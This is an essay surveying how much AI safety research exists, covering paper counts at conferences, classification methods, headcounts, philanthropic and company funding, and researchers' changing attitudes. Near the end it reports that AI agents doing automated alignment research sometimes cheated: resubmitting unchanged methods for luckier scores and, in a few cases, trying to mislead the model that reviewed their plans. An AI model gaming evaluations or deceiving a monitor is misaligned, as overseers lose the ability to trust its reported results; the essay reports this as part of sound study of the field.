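A 2019 post, *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?*, repeats the comparison with Google Scholar results since 2018. "Dung beetles" had 1,830 results and "human extinction" had 449. Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" raised the extinction count to 940, and adding natural threats such as supervolcanoes raised it to 1,180. When the search excluded results that were only citations, the dung beetle count fell to 1,080, below the count for extinction. But in a sample of the results, all the beetle papers were about beetles, while many of the extinction papers were not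 about the risk of extinction.

Even an accurate count of papers would not measure all the work on a subject. The post points out that governments probably spend far more on preventing human extinction than on dung beetles. It also suggests an innocent reason for the gap in papers. A student who wants to study dung beetles can set traps in a nearby park, but few classes teach human extinction and few people have listed its open questions. Some of the neglect may therefore be a tractability problem, because people don't know how to start.

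### About 2 per cent of all AI articles

*The state of global AI safety research*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, reports that researchers published about 30,000 articles on AI safety between 2017 and 2022, or about 2 per cent of all AI research. The yearly number of safety articles grew by 315 per cent, more than quadrupling. But ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that AI research as a whole more than doubled over the same years, so safety's share can only have about doubled.

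A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 safety articles for 2018 to 2023, still about 2 per cent of AI research. ETO's data now extend to 2024 and include 11,829 safety articles with American authors since 2019. ETO gives these as 21 per cent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. The same calculation with ETO's figures for all AI research gives about 1.84 million articles, so safety's share is about 3 per cent. The share is about 4.5 per cent for American authors and 1.5 per cent for Chinese ones. Semafor, also using ETO's data, reported 5 per cent for American authors and 1 per cent for Chinese ones for 2017 to 2021.

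The rise from 2 to 3 per cent may not be real. American authors wrote 30 per cent of the 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 13,500, according to the earlier figures. The new figure for 2019 to 2024 is about 1,700 lower. The second period drops 2018 and adds 2024, so for both figures to be right, American output would have to be lower in 2024 than in 2018. Yet the observatory also finds that American output grew by 66 per cent between 2019 and 2024. The most likely explanation is a change in the data. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate information about where authors work and a new classification of research fields.

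Growth rates within the latest edition are safer to compare. American safety articles grew by 66 per cent between 2019 and 2024, while all American AI articles grew by 35 per cent. In China, safety articles grew by 365 per cent and all AI articles by 119 per cent. Safety's share of AI articles therefore rose by nearly a quarter in the United States and roughly doubled in China.

ETO defines AI safety research very broadly, as research meant to ensure that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in the real world. This includes work on robustness (whether a system still works when its input is noisy or unfamiliar), explainability and bias. It usually excludes policy research, most work on privacy, and research agendas. For example, the definition would include a paper on helping a self-driving car see in fog, but probably not the agenda by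 Hendrycks and colleagues on unsolved safety problems.

To apply the definition to so many articles, ETO had staff label some by hand. It then wrote rules, mostly based on keywords, to reproduce their labels, and kept the rules that were right at least 74 per cent of the time. It used these rules to label a much larger set of articles, then trained a classifier on that set. The classifier sometimes makes mistakes, and ETO calls its numbers estimates.

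Safety articles average about twice as many citations as AI articles overall (33 versus 16 in the first edition). Safety's share of AI research would be about 4 per cent if measured by citations instead of articles.

### Two counts of conference papers

Most peer-reviewed technical work on safety appears at conferences on machine learning and language processing. Two groups recently used language models to classify every paper accepted at some of these conferences, based only on its title and abstract.

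One group used the model DeepSeek V4 Flash to classify 55,794 papers from three large machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2019 to 2026. Each paper was assigned to safety, reliability, ethics or general capabilities. The safety class, for work on the most advanced systems and on misalignment, received 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent. The group adjusted its instructions to the model until it thought the results were fair. It also published the model's reasoning for every paper, which lets outsiders check individual decisions but does not replace an error rate.

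Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro covered ten conferences from 2020 to 2025, excluding workshops, for *Whose Safety?*, which argues that safety research overlooks racial harm. Of the 69,290 papers, about 77 per cent came from machine-learning conferences, 21 per cent from language-processing ones and 2.5 per cent from three conferences on ethics and society. They counted a paper as safety research if it was mainly about understanding, aligning or protecting highly capable systems to prevent catastrophes, such as the systems escaping control or helping people make weapons. They classed papers on the reliability of narrower systems separately.

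Silva and Oduro sorted the papers in two stages. First, a cheap model screened all of them, with instructions to keep unclear cases as safety or ethics. This gave 3,172 possible safety papers. A model with much longer instructions then assessed how central safety was to each one. It dropped those in which safety was a side issue, which left 2,182 papers, or 3.1 per cent of the total.

To test the labels, they ran a model from another company on samples of the papers. The two models agreed on 98 per cent of papers about whether to keep them in the first stage. They agreed on 85 per cent about whether safety or ethics was central enough, but most papers passed, so two models that passed most papers at random would often agree too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning agreement no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.89 for the first stage but only 0.46 for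 the second.

One of the two researchers then judged the disputed papers herself. She agreed with the original model in 29 of 34 cases on whether safety or ethics was central, but in only 12 of 30 on whether to keep a paper in the first stage. In the other 18, the model had kept a paper that she would have dropped. These errors matter less because the second stage is meant to remove such papers. The more serious problem is that nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, and they could both have been wrong.

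| Year | Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Share | Safety papers at ten conferences (*Whose Safety?*) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 of 2,701 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 26 of 3,669 | 0.7% | 34 of 6,946 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 101 of 6,619 | 1.5% | 160 of 10,736 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 of 8,905 | 4.2% | 580 of 14,513 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 of 12,249 | 6.1% | 1,282 of 20,160 | 6.4% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 of 11,979 | 8.3% | – | – |

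The two counts agree closely, but they aren't independent. Both use DeepSeek models and four classes with almost the same names, and all three conferences in the smaller count are also in the larger one. Their agreement shows that the method gives stable results, but it is much weaker evidence that the method measures the right thing.

The missing conference probably makes little difference to the figure for 2026, because safety has had a similar share at all three.

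### How fast has the share grown?

Silva and Oduro counted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, about a 38-fold increase. Over the same period, the total number of papers the conferences accepted grew 2.9-fold, and safety's share of them rose about 13-fold, from 0.49 to 6.36 per cent. If the share had stayed at its 2020 level, the conferences would have accepted about 99 safety papers in 2025.

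The 13-fold rise is fragile because it starts from only 34 papers. Silva and Oduro report that the share of papers passing the first stage was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher in every year than the share passing both. The first-stage share must therefore have been about 2 to 2.5 per cent in 2020 and about 8 per cent in 2025, which is only a three- to fourfold rise. They treat the constant gap as evidence that the growth is real, and it is, since the share rises by about six percentage points either way. But the multiple depends on whether borderline papers are counted.

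The smaller count has the same weakness. The share it measures rose 25-fold between 2019 and 2026, but from a base of nine papers. If the model missed another nine in 2019, the true rise was about half as large.

The share jumped between 2023 and 2024 in both counts. Silva and Oduro note that other accounts date the institutional rise of AI safety to 2023. The release of chat models also seems to have contributed, because much of the growth came from research on them. Papers about understanding how models work fell from 56 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 33 per cent in 2025, while papers on attacking, testing and restraining models rose from 18 to 60 per cent. Some of these researchers may have worried about human-level AI, and others may just have been interested in finding flaws in a new kind of system.

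### The same papers under another definition

Roytburg and Miller define safety more broadly. They searched twelve conferences for papers containing words associated with safety or ethics and had a language model remove the irrelevant ones. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 matched only safety words, 2,959 only ethics words, and 609 both.

Silva and Oduro found 4,317 of these papers in their own collection and compared the labels. The two teams mostly agreed on which papers were about ethics. But of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, Silva and Oduro's model put only 27 per cent under safety. It put 31 per cent under reliability, 32 per cent under general machine learning and 10 per cent under ethics.

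Most of the disagreement comes from different definitions of safety research. Roytburg and Miller followed the broad agenda of Hendrycks and colleagues, which treats a system's failure in unfamiliar conditions as a safety problem whether or not the system is very capable. Silva and Oduro counted such work only if it concerned highly capable systems. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from vocabulary. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, a "conservative" method avoids overestimating how well an untried action will work, which may have nothing to do with preventing harm.

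Both definitions are valid. The broad one is useful for finding out whether engineers care about reliable machines, but it makes research on human-level AI look far more common than it is.

The share also depends on which papers are searched. ETO defines safety more broadly than the three-conference count does, but its share for 2019 to 2024 is only a little higher, at about 3 per cent against 1.9 per cent. This is because ETO compares safety with every English-language article on AI, including a huge number that apply AI to other fields. Nearly 200,000 of these are about medicine, more than three times the number about safety.

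### How much of it concerns human-level AI?

Three topics make up 72 per cent of the safety papers in *Whose Safety?*. Interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model, has 761 papers. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, has 422, and training models to behave as people want has 398.

The topics closest to the catastrophes that people fear from advanced AI are almost absent:

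- Scheming and deception, in which a model secretly works toward goals of its own: 14 papers.
- Dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could, for example, carry out a serious cyberattack: 11 papers.
- Control, which tries to keep a model from doing harm even if it works against its operators: 2 papers.
- Biorisk, the danger that a model helps someone cause an epidemic: 1 paper.

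Together these come to 28 papers, which is 1.3 per cent of the safety papers and 0.04 per cent of all 69,290. Silva and Oduro count only these as research on catastrophic risk, which is too strict. Another 113 papers are about scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise a system whose work they can't easily check. That problem hardly arises until machines rival human experts. There are also 37 papers on agent foundations (the mathematical theory of how a goal-directed system reasons and acts), 18 on monitoring models and 3 on models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study them. The total is then 199 papers, or about one in every 350 AI papers.

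| What counts as safety, at the same ten conferences | Papers, 2020–2025 | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming, dangerous capabilities, control and biorisk | 28 | 0.04% |
| Those plus oversight, agent foundations, monitoring and deliberately misbehaving models | 199 | 0.3% |
| All safety topics except interpretability and red-teaming | 999 | 1.4% |
| All safety topics | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| All papers that passed the first stage as safety | 3,172 | 4.6% |

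The three-conference count has more papers on scheming, dangerous capabilities, control and biorisk, with 101 out of 2,328. This is probably partly because it ends later, and dangerous-capability evaluations and research on scheming have only recently begun to appear at these conferences. The models may also have sorted papers into topics differently. With numbers this small, classifying a few dozen papers differently can change the result severalfold. Even so, the 101 papers are only 0.18 per cent of all the papers the three conferences accepted.

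It is harder to decide whether to include interpretability. If a very capable model might hide its intentions, researchers would want to look inside it instead of trusting its behaviour, so interpretability could be essential. But Silva and Oduro's rules also admit work on toy models if it offers general insight into how models reason, and nobody knows how many of these methods will work on far more capable systems. Researchers may also study a model's internals out of curiosity or to improve its performance. It is therefore reasonable to count some of the 761 papers, but not all, as preparation for human-level AI.

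Many red-teaming papers are about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules. They show that companies can't yet make a model reliably stay within the limits they set, and this failure would matter much more in a machine that could do most jobs. But in a jailbreak the threat comes from the user. I. J. Good worried in 1970 about the machine's own motivation, which even a perfect defence against jailbreaks would do little to address.

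In 2013, Bostrom warned that new money for existential risks might go to minor risks that established disciplines could study with familiar methods, rather than to larger ones such as machine superintelligence. The conference papers partly fit this prediction. Nearly 94 per cent of the safety papers in *Whose Safety?* rely on automated metrics, the ordinary way to test a machine-learning method, and jailbreaks are easy to score. Agent foundations, which produces nothing that can be scored, went from 6 papers in 2020 to about 8 in 2025, while safety as a whole grew 38-fold. Control and scheming also have few papers, but that may be because the topics are new, since they were hard to study by experiment until models were capable enough to scheme.

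### Authors from outside the safety organisations

The group behind the three-conference count also searched the full text of the safety papers it had counted for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A link could be an author's employer or a thank-you in the acknowledgements. The list includes large companies such as Google DeepMind, whose researchers appear on 107 of the papers.

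In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the group could retrieve had one, or 16 per cent. Nine papers are too few for a reliable percentage, but the share was also higher across all the years before 2026. About 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a link over the full eight years, which implies that about a third of the papers from before 2026 did. The group thinks it missed around 10 per cent of the links, too few to explain the difference.

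The dedicated organisations are publishing more than ever, but other researchers have overtaken them. Papers with no link to these organisations rose from 4 in 2019 to 804 in 2026. This is good evidence against the old complaint that only a few non-profit institutes study AI safety, at least under the definition of safety used for the classifier. The newcomers may be working on the same problems as the organisations, or they may mostly be writing papers that have little to do with human-level AI. To find out, someone would have to score each paper for its relevance to existential risk. The group considered this but found that language models judge such relevance poorly and that people sometimes disagree about it too.

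### Work that conferences never see

Much safety research never reaches a conference and appears instead in workshops, which both counts leave out, or as preprints, company reports or blog posts. In a 2022 survey by Thibodeau and colleagues, about half of the respondents said they mainly shared their research on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment work. The two papers on control at ten conferences in six years are therefore a poor guide to how many people study control.

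Conference counts also miss work on capabilities, and they may miss more of it than they miss of safety work. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, companies produced over 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025. Developers released 80 of that year's 95 notable models without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts such as training data size for several of their largest systems. A company has commercial reasons to keep a better training method secret, but fewer reasons to hide a new way of testing for deception. If companies hold back more of their capabilities research than of their safety research, safety makes up a larger share of published papers than of all the research done.

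*Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) gives a somewhat fuller picture. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, written between January 2020 and March 2025 at five companies and six American universities. For Anthropic and OpenAI, it includes papers from the companies' own websites, which adds reports that no conference reviewed but still leaves out work the companies never publish.

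### What the companies publish

Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) tried to measure safety's share of the publications of three leading companies. Finke gathered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (going back to 2016), 86 from Anthropic's (going back to 2021) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index of publications (which starts in 2023). A language model judged from each title whether the item was probably about safety, and Finke fitted a curve to the results for each company.

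Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. The fall surprised Finke, because Anthropic has a reputation as the most safety-minded of the three. He concluded that Anthropic mostly earned this reputation around 2023, and that people who judged the companies only by their current output might rank it and OpenAI equally. But he acknowledged that the fall might only mean that Anthropic had more to say about its products.

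Readers of the cross-posted *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found a more basic problem, which is that Finke had not searched the separate alignment website where Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts. The count omits those posts, so the apparent decline could come partly from where the company publishes its work. Finke agreed that he would need to produce a new version.

The figures for the three companies also don't measure the same thing. A paper in DeepMind's index is less significant than a post on the front page of OpenAI's site. DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models, which makes its safety share look low even if it puts as much effort as its rivals into making its main models safe. Finke still thought the DeepMind figure was the closest of the three to how researchers actually divide their time.

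One reader argued that the important number is the share of work on the most advanced language models that goes to safety, and that counting publications can't measure it because companies rarely publish that work. Finke had expected successful results to be published after about six months. The reader replied that companies almost never publish research that improves the best models, though many are still good about publishing commercially useful safety work.

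## How many people and how much money go into safety research?

About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, according to the most detailed count. That count covers only organisations that describe their work as AI safety, and a looser estimate puts the total at a few thousand. Philanthropists will probably commit about $1.8 billion to the field in 2026, more than three times as much as in 2025. AI companies' own spending on safety is mostly unknown and could be more than the philanthropic total.

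### A count of organisations

The 2025 count updates the same analyst's 2022 count. For both, the analyst listed organisations, estimated each one's staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs) and added up the results.

| Kind of work | 2022 | 2025 | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical (policy, governance, advocacy) | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

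For 2025, the analyst found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and recent publications. The staff figure for each organisation was an intuitive guess. The technical list has about 70 organisations, more than half with five people or fewer. Britain's AI Security Institute is the largest employer across the two lists, with 50 technical and 25 non-technical staff.

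Some of the growth in non-technical work comes from a wider definition. The 2022 count was meant to include only researchers. The 2025 count includes about 80 people at advocacy groups such as PauseAI and 50 at the European AI Office, a regulator. The 2022 non-technical figure is also doubtful, because one reader argued that year that it should be about 55.

### Errors in both directions

A university researcher who works on technical safety objected that the 2025 count measures how many people work at AI safety organisations. Many academics study safety without using the label or belonging to such an organisation, and the analyst agreed that the count omits them. The conference papers support this objection, since most of the recent ones on safety had no link to a safety organisation. The list also includes few Chinese institutes, and it can undercount staff at the organisations it does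 include. For example, it gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley 10 technical FTEs, while someone who works there estimated 18.

Other entries are too high. The list has 25 FTEs for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which studies many ethical and social questions about AI. A staff member thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the risks of very advanced AI, which would make the right figure about six. Apart Research, a training and research group, appeared twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other.

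The company figures are the least certain. The analyst estimated that there were 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, mostly from research agendas and publications. One reader thought DeepMind's team had more than 40 people. The method also misses engineers who spend part of their time on safety, and companies this large could employ many of them.

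Another reader noticed that estimates for past years keep going up. In 2022 the analyst estimated that fewer than 50 people had done technical safety research in 2016, but the 2025 version puts the number above 100. The reader reasoned that if the analyst overlooks people at first and finds them only years later, the latest figure is probably too low as well, and the true number could be 50 to 100 per cent higher. That would mean 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs in 2025.

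Part of the revision comes from a change in method. The 2022 version assumed that every organisation began with one person and grew steadily. The 2025 version gives each organisation its present size from the year it began, so DeepMind appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010, when the company was new. The analyst accepted that this makes the early figures too high. The upward revisions are therefore weaker evidence that people were missed than they seem, though the academics and the Berkeley centre are reason enough to think the total is too low.

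The same assumption makes growth look too slow, because it makes the figures for early years too high. A curve fitted to the 2025 version's figures rises by 21 per cent a year. One reader compared this with 30 to 40 per cent for capabilities research, an estimate based on the number of machine-learning papers and the growth of the leading companies. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025. Since the 21 per cent figure is too low, the comparison can't show that safety research is falling behind.

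### Why another estimate is a few thousand

80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* cites 1,100 and says this is probably an undercount, for the same reason as the university researcher. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand people focus their work on the most important risks from AGI. It publishes no list or calculation for this estimate, so nobody can check it entry by entry.

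The two estimates differ mainly in what they include:

- The lower one counts FTEs, while the higher one counts people.
- The lower one requires an organisation to present itself as working on AI safety. The higher one includes anyone with the right focus, wherever they work.
- The higher one covers a wide set of dangers. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* notes that not all of these people work on machines that might seek power for themselves, which is the danger Good described in 1970.

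The number of people who study that last danger is probably below a few thousand, and possibly well below 1,100, since the lower count also includes work on jailbreaks and the misuse of AI. 80,000 Hours' own estimate for 2022 was about 300 people. The field has clearly grown since then, but part of the increase from 300 to a few thousand probably comes from a broader definition of the field.

To show how small the field is, 80,000 Hours notes that a single conservation charity, the Nature Conservancy, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees and that the World Health Organization has over 8,000. These comparisons are fair but limited, because most people at a conservation charity are not researchers and the size of other organizations doesn't show how many people the problem needs. The analyst behind the 2025 count illustrated how widely that number can vary with two extreme cases, the Apollo programme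 with about 400,000 workers and the law of gravitation with one.

### The supply of people in 2026

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. A review of the evidence on AI safety jobs, based on everything its author could find by late April, named a reliable 2026 headcount as one of the figures that someone should publish. The best estimate it could cite was from 2023.

According to the review, between 2,000 and 2,500 people should complete research fellowships in AI safety in 2026, and several hundred more should complete fellowships in policy and governance. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, reports that 80 per cent of its fellows from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety.

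If even half of the research fellows of 2026 did the same, the field would gain at least 1,000 people in a year, about as many as the 2025 count. The gain may be smaller, because one person can take two fellowships in a row, and the shorter or remote programmes may place fewer of their fellows than MATS does. The field also lacks senior researchers to supervise beginners, so employers choose newcomers who can already work alone. The number of fellows is therefore a better measure of interest in the field than of its size.

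### Money from philanthropists

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and building the field of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

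The following table combines Coefficient Giving's own figures with rough estimates for other funders, which come from a compilation of their public statements.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | 2026 (expected), $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351 | over 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
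| Smaller funders | 29 | 50 |
| Total | about 505 | about 1,780 |

The 2026 total is uncertain. Longview's figure is the amount for the first half of the year, doubled. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people in the same programme. The total may also count some money twice, because funders give to one another.

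Money committed in one year may also be spent over several. Coefficient Giving lists recent commitments of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years to the research group Epoch AI. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. If most of the 2026 money has to last two or three years, annual spending will be well below $1.8 billion for now.

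Even so, GiveWell's old impression that philanthropists give the topic little attention is out of date. Funding has also grown faster than the number of researchers. The 2025 list gave Redwood 10 FTEs, so the new grant comes to about $3.5 million a year for each of them. Redwood will presumably hire more people, and Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to spend more on computing and competitive salaries. But a funder can approve a grant in 12 days, as Coefficient Giving did for a new institute to bring mathematicians into safety research, while a laboratory may need years to find and train good staff. Coefficient Giving says its own growth depends mainly on staff time, and the April review found only 30 to 60 people worldwide who make grants in AI safety.

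The field also depends heavily on a few donors. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the expected total, and most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025, but that figure covers all its causes. If Tuna and Moskovitz stopped funding safety research, the work done outside the companies could shrink faster than it grew.

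### Money from governments and companies

Government spending is hard to add up because it is divided among institutes, regulators and ordinary research grants, but staff costs can be roughly estimated from headcount. Britain's institute, the European AI Office and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation have about 135 of the 1,100 FTEs. At an assumed $300,000 each, they would cost about $40 million a year. The assumed cost may be wrong, and the estimate leaves out computing and grants to universities, but spending on staff at these three bodies is clearly small compared with philanthropic funding.

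There isn't even a rough total for companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not disclosed what they spend on safety research, so outsiders have to guess the size of their safety teams from their publications. Anthropic made part of its accounts public on 26 October, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for a planned sale of shares. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the company had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure. The computing figure doesn't separate training from serving customers, or safety from capabilities.

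A prospectus may also be a poor place to look for safety spending. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the company wants investors to see it as a fairly normal business and plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Companies have the opposite incentive when they talk to regulators.

### The comparison with $725 billion

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital goods in 2026, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. That is about 400 times the expected philanthropic money for safety, though the two are different kinds of spending.

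Most of the $725 billion buys chips, buildings and power equipment, much of which will serve customers. Some will run search engines, advertising and ordinary cloud services that have little to do with human-level AI. The equipment lasts for several years, while a researcher's annual salary pays for one year of work. The $725 billion also excludes the salaries of capabilities researchers, and the philanthropic figure excludes the safety research that companies do on those same chips. The Indian Express cites a tally of up to $807 billion for Anthropic's commitments, but that total is similarly easy to misread because it covers a decade, depends partly on conditions and includes computing for customers.

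A fairer comparison is between spending on safety research and spending on capabilities research. Nobody has published the figures needed, so the following estimates rest on assumptions. At the rate of the first half of 2026, Anthropic spends about $18 billion a year on computing. Suppose that half of this, $9 billion, goes to capabilities research, as Gan assumed for a model laboratory, and that all the leading companies together spend five times as much on such research, or $45 billion. The comparison then depends on how much of their computing the companies use for safety.

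| Comparison | Safety, $ billion | Other side, $ billion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy and the capital spending of four companies | 1.8 | 725 | 1 to 400 |
| Philanthropy and research computing, if companies use none for safety | 1.8 | 45 | 1 to 25 |
| The same, if companies use 1% of all their computing for safety | 2.7 | 45 | 1 to 17 |
| The same, if companies use 5% | 6.3 | 45 | 1 to 7 |

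In the last case, the companies would spend more than twice as much on safety as all the philanthropists. Gan also assumed the 5 per cent rather than measuring it. The sums leave out company salaries on both sides, and they count all philanthropic money as research money, although some of it pays for training and policy work.

A comparison of people also depends on who counts as a capabilities researcher. A 2022 estimate put the number at over 100,000, or about 170 for every technical safety researcher in 2025, but it included everyone who does AI research. The analyst behind the headcount preferred to include only those who work on advancing the most capable systems. If there are 5,000 to 10,000 of them, a guess based on the size of companies like OpenAI, the ratio is between 8 and 17 to one. Safety research made up 6 per cent of conference papers in 2025, which implies a ratio of about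 15 to one.

The three approaches agree more closely than one would expect, since two of them depend on round numbers that could be off by a factor of several. Still, they suggest an imbalance closer to 10 or 20 to one than to 400 to one. To narrow the range, outsiders would need to know what share of its researchers and computing each company assigns to safety.

### AI systems that do safety research

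A headcount also assumes that people do the research, which is becoming less true. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents looked for ways to train bad behaviour out of other models. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. Anthropic had already begun to explore the idea in April in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which is about whether language models can help people supervise machines smarter than they are.

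Chen and colleagues chose ten failures that researchers can already measure, such as deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and obeying jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results. If a second model approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour on a single chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could see one another's scores and build on the best ideas, but they were not allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour or train on the tests.

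The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

A model that went from 40 to 70 out of 100 would score 30/60, or 0.5. The researchers combined the scores from three to five such tests with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if the model fails to improve on even one of them. They also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

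The agents found methods that worked for all ten failures. According to Anthropic, these methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. The best methods also helped on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, the team paid 28 human researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. The researchers had worked on technical safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had published on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then tested. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting from a human idea made no difference to how well the agents did.

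The best-known figure from the study exaggerates the agents' advantage over the humans. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score and the humans closed 20 per cent, but the human figure is the average of six people's proposals. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20 per cent better than the best human one, which means that the best human idea closed something like 60 to 70 per cent of the gap.

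The larger problem is that the humans had one attempt each, while the agents made about 150 and learned from every result. Chen and colleagues add that the best of 150 noisy scores will tend to be too high. Anthropic therefore doesn't treat the result as a direct comparison, but as evidence for a way of working in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them. Researchers at the leading companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have done better than the 28 participants.

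An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960, less than one researcher's pay for seven hours, though this excludes the cost of the chips used for training. A funder can now buy more of this kind of research without hiring anyone, so headcount alone is an incomplete measure of how much research gets done. Two laboratories with 40 researchers each could do very different amounts of work if one had ten times the computing power.

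Agents can also speed up capabilities research, so they won't necessarily favour safety. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities, because it is easier to get feedback on whether a model has become more capable than on whether it has become better aligned. Harder failures may appear only when a model works for days, and an agent can't try 150 fixes in two days if each test takes a week.

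Agents have no score to improve when no test can yet detect a failure. Someone has to notice the problem, devise a test, and judge whether a higher score reflects better behaviour. Even good tests call for some care, since the study's team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In a few, it tried to mislead the model that reviewed its plans. The monitor caught these partly because the agents wrote down what they were doing, and Anthropic warns that future models may not.

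## Do AI researchers take long-term risk more seriously than they did?

AI researchers take long-term risk more seriously than they did in 2009, when a panel of leading figures thought the public needed reassurance about it. The clearest change is a rise in support for safety research, and most of that rise had happened by 2021. Researchers' estimates of the risk have changed much less.

### Collective statements since 2009

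In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of AAAI, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, who later made the comparison with overpopulation on Mars.

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, an interim report by Horvitz and Selman (2009), reports that the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. One subgroup suggested that researchers tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were and turn to shorter-term problems. The panel met at Asilomar, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of altering genes. The biologists had recently halted some of their own research, but Horvitz and Selman saw no such urgency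 in AI, where researchers openly called progress disappointing.

Despite their scepticism, the panel's members agreed that people should study how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted technical work on what an intelligence explosion would be and how likely it was. This was reasonable, since a little research can show whether a danger deserves more.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalls that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist to the panel. Five years later, he saw a change of sentiment among "a good fraction of AI researchers", which he attributed mainly to machine perception finally starting to work. That progress is a reason to expect advanced AI sooner, but it has little bearing on whether people could control it.

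In 2015 AI researchers and others signed an open letter that called for research on making AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable. They thought the benefits could be huge and wanted research on how to avoid the pitfalls. Someone who thought the idea of human extinction by AI was absurd could easily have signed it.

The statement of May 2023 was harder for such a person to sign, because its single sentence called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Field (2025) writes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that the signatories included many of the most notable people in AI. But the statement gave no probability of extinction and proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about both could sign it.

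A July 2026 letter called "Pacing the Frontier", signed by over 1,100 employees of AI companies, was about how fast companies should develop the most advanced systems. By contrast, the 2009 panel had consisted mostly of academics who thought loss of control unlikely.

### What signatures can't show

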